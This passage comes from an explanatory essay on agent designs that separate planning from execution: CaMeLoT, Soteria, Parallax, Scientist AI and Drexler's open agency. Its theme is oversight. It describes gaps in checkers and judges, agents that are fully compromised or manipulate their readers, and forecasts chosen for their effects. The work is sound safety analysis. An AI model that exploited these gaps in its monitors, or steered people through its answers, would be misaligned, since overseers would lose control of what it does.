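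Nguyen found that having language models check their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because the models got confused about time and made arithmetic errors. Symbolic programs handle both time and arithmetic well. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, VerAct succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraints. Guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time.

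The absence of violations is impressive, but it covers only the constraints that someone had written down. A checker with a rule for a drug's maximum dose will stop an overdose, but it will pass a moderate dose of the wrong drug unless another rule covers that mistake.

Some rules concern a whole plan and not any single action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, when it is about to happen. They can't easily express the requirement that a security team's agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT writes this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

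Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

It then translates the agent's program into a map of every state the program can be in and every step between them. A model checker, a standard tool for searching such maps, looks for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the language model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. All of this happens before any tool runs, so the checker can catch a bad plan before it does harm. The map treats a loop as free to stop or continue at any point, so the checker won't miss a violation because of a loop, but it can also reject a safe plan.

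*Soteria* (2026) also verifies a plan before running it. At each point s in the plan, it keeps a logical description Σ(s) of every situation the agent could be in. For a step that the plan takes only under condition g, the description at the next point s′ is

Σ(s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

where δ adds whatever the step makes true. After a tool call, this is the tool's postcondition, a statement of what its result will satisfy. *Soteria* uses these descriptions to check, among other things, that the plan can always move towards an end without getting stuck.

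Such a proof depends on the postconditions. If a payment tool's listed postcondition is that the customer has been paid, but the real service only queues payments, the proof remains valid even though the customer has not yet been paid.

Checks of this kind also need a complete plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that with formats such as ReAct, the whole plan can be checked only after the model has produced its full sequence of thoughts and actions. An agent that runs each call as the model produces it has already acted by then.

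### Separate contexts

Separation may also affect how well an agent thinks. Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared three designs on the MCPBench benchmark as the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25. The first design used a single model in one context for everything. The second split the planner from the executor but had them share a memory, and the third put the planner, the executor and the memory on separate servers. All three used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

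| | Single context | Fully separated |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy (out of 10) | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Awareness of dependencies between steps (out of 10) | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Time with 6 distractors | 71 seconds | 189 seconds |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 seconds | 260 seconds |
| Increase in time | 3.24 times | 1.38 times |

The single-context agent was better at details, such as filling in a tool's arguments correctly. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o uses the raw record of its tool calls as a kind of chain of thought, which a separate planner doesn't have. The partly separated design ranked first on none of the five quality measures.

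*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* describes the separated design as more stable because it slowed down much less as distractors increased. It was still the slower of the two with both the fewest and the most distractors. Every design completed all 15 tasks in each configuration, which is too few to show which design fails less often, and the study didn't test safety. The results suggest that reading the results of earlier actions is part of reasoning well about the next one, so a design that hides those results from the planner will have to compensate for their absence.

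### Parallax and its judge

Fokou's Parallax (April 2026) divides an agent more strictly than the other designs, with a rule that the reasoning part can't execute and the executing part can't reason. The agent runs in a process without access to files, networks or tools. An engine in another process has that access, and a validator checks every action the agent proposes. In tests that assumed the agent was fully compromised, the default settings blocked 98.9% of 280 adversarial cases and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280 adversarial cases, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

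The separation between reasoning and execution holds up well on the agent's side but not on the engine's. The engine is supposed only to execute, but its validator sends hard cases, which need judgement, to a language model that reasons about them. When Parallax blocked all 280 adversarial cases, the language model made the decision in 73 of them. Fixed rules and simpler classifiers handled nearly all the rest.

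This is hard to avoid, because a simple rule can't tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one. The judge in Parallax receives no information about the conversation or the task, so that nothing in them can manipulate it. Fokou acknowledges that the judge therefore sometimes lacks the context to tell a harmful action from a harmless one. All three cases that got through under the default settings were misjudgements of this kind.

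### From "separated" to "safe"

The designs keep different things apart, and in most of them some judgement remains near the tools.

| Design | What it mainly separates | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Planning from untrusted data | The planner, and the executor if it is also an agent |
| CaMeL | Information | The planner and the quarantined model |
| ELBA | Permissions | The model that writes the programs |
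| VerAct | Intelligence (a language model proposes and explicit rules check) | The proposer, and whoever wrote the rules |
| Separate contexts on MCPBench | Information and roles | The planner and the executor |
| Parallax | Processes and permissions | The agent and the validator's language model |

People who move from "separated" to "safe" are relying on an argument like this:

1. The part that reasons can't execute anything.
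2. Every action it proposes has to pass a check.
3. The check stops every harmful action.
4. So the system carries out no harmful actions.

The argument is valid, and a well-built separation can establish its first two premises. The third premise concerns what the checker can recognise, and running the checker in its own process doesn't help establish it.

Suppose the furniture company lets its accounts agent issue credits of up to $50 to existing customers. The agent misreads a price list and concludes that the company has overcharged everyone. It then issues 2,000 credits of $40 each. Every credit is within the limit and goes to an existing customer, so the checker passes them all, and the company loses $80,000. A cap on the daily total would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to add one.

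The designs also differ in which parts they trust. CaMeL treats the user's request and the privileged model as trusted, and protects them from outside text. If the privileged model misunderstands the request or learned a bad goal in training, the interpreter will still run its program unless a policy forbids it. Parallax is designed on the assumption that the reasoning part may be entirely compromised, so it doesn't depend on a well-behaved planner, but it has to judge each action with very little context. A company worried about both problems could combine the two approaches, but it would have to accept the restrictions of each.

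Separation still makes checking easier. An agent with access to two tools can go wrong in fewer ways than one with a full command line, and a small checker is easier to test than a large model. That is a good reason to build these systems, but it is far from enough to support the conclusion in the fourth step.

### A system with no executor

Fokou leaves outside the scope of Parallax the case where an agent may persuade its user to do something harmful by hand. A check on tool calls can't block the text an agent writes to its user. Persuasion is the main way a system with no tools could affect the world. Writers on AI safety have long called such a system an "oracle", meaning an AI that only answers questions.

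In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a detailed modern version of this separation. A world model forms theories and an inference machine answers questions, and both express their uncertainty. Training would reward the system for finding good explanations and accurate probabilities, not for achieving anything in the world. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring it closer to the single best solution of this training problem, whereas they cite evidence that it can make current systems more deceptive.

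They acknowledge that its answers could have effects. Their example is an election forecast, which may change how people vote and so help bring about the result it predicts. A system that learned to choose among such forecasts for their effects would be acting through its readers.

One proposed safeguard is to have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence on anything else. A forecast for that world can't be true merely because the system announced it, so there would be nothing to gain from picking a self-fulfilling forecast.

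This addresses how the system arrives at an answer, but people in the real world still read the answer. Suppose a manager asks how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt, and the system estimates 30% on the assumption that nobody will hear the forecast. The manager hears it and drops the supplier, which then goes bankrupt for lack of orders. The forecast may still have been accurate for the imagined world in which nobody heard it.

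Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest a further safeguard. A second instance of Scientist AI would check whether an answer would influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, such as by swaying an election. If so, the system would withhold the answer. The second instance has to predict what will happen when people read the answer, which is the influence that the imagined world leaves out. It also needs guidelines on which kinds of influence are acceptable, since useful advice is supposed to influence people. Withholding an answer can also have consequences, for example if the answer was a warning.

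Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail would allow the action if the estimate is low enough. The paper deliberately avoids equations, but the rule amounts to allowing action a when

P(harm | a) < τ

where τ is the risk that people are willing to accept. Much depends on how they apply it. If τ is 1% and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of causing harm, the guardrail will allow every one of them, and about five will cause harm on average. A limit on each action therefore has to go with a limit on the total.

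In this role, Scientist AI helps to authorise actions, and no action goes ahead without its estimate. By the effect test, its answers often count as actions, as the accounts agent's advice about the supplier did. But Bengio and colleagues are worried about something more specific, a system that selects its outputs to bring about a goal. An output can have effects without being selected for them, as when a thermometer's reading affects what people wear.

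The argument for Scientist AI depends on the premise that training can produce a very capable system that answers questions without using its answers to pursue goals, not on the premise that answering is harmless because it is only thinking. The paper gives reasons to hope this is possible and lays out a research plan, but removing the tools from an existing model would not produce such a system.

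### Dividing the roles

Drexler's open agency model is another alternative to a single powerful agent. People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce a variety of plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans and help people select one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while further systems monitor the results and suggest revisions. Drexler intends this approach for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that one agent may be efficient and unproblematic for a narrow task with fast decisions, such as driving a car.

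Drexler stresses that the model describes roles and relationships, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A very capable system could fill any of the roles, including carrying out a step. The division also doesn't assume that planners are harmless.

The safety of an open agency is supposed to come from how its parts are arranged. A single agent's plans may stay internal, in a form nobody can read. In an open agency, a plan has to be explicit enough for another system to carry out, so people and critics can examine it and reject it if it is poorly explained. Most plans are discarded anyway. Each step is small, so a mistake may be caught before it does much damage.

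Unlike Scientist AI, this approach doesn't need a model that is guaranteed to have no goals. It can tolerate an imperfect planner because critics review the plans, and an imperfect implementer because its budget is limited. But it depends more on how the systems relate to one another. If the planner, the critics and the monitors are copies of one model, they may all miss the same flaw, so it is essential that the critics be diverse and independent, as Drexler insists.

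An open agency passes a lot of text between systems, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how an untrusted passage can become a trusted instruction along the way. An implementer's report to the planner would need the same treatment as a tool result in their two-channel design, with its origin still attached. Drexler also warns that people could still build dangerous agents outside an open agency, and that preventing this may take human coordination that is difficult to achieve.
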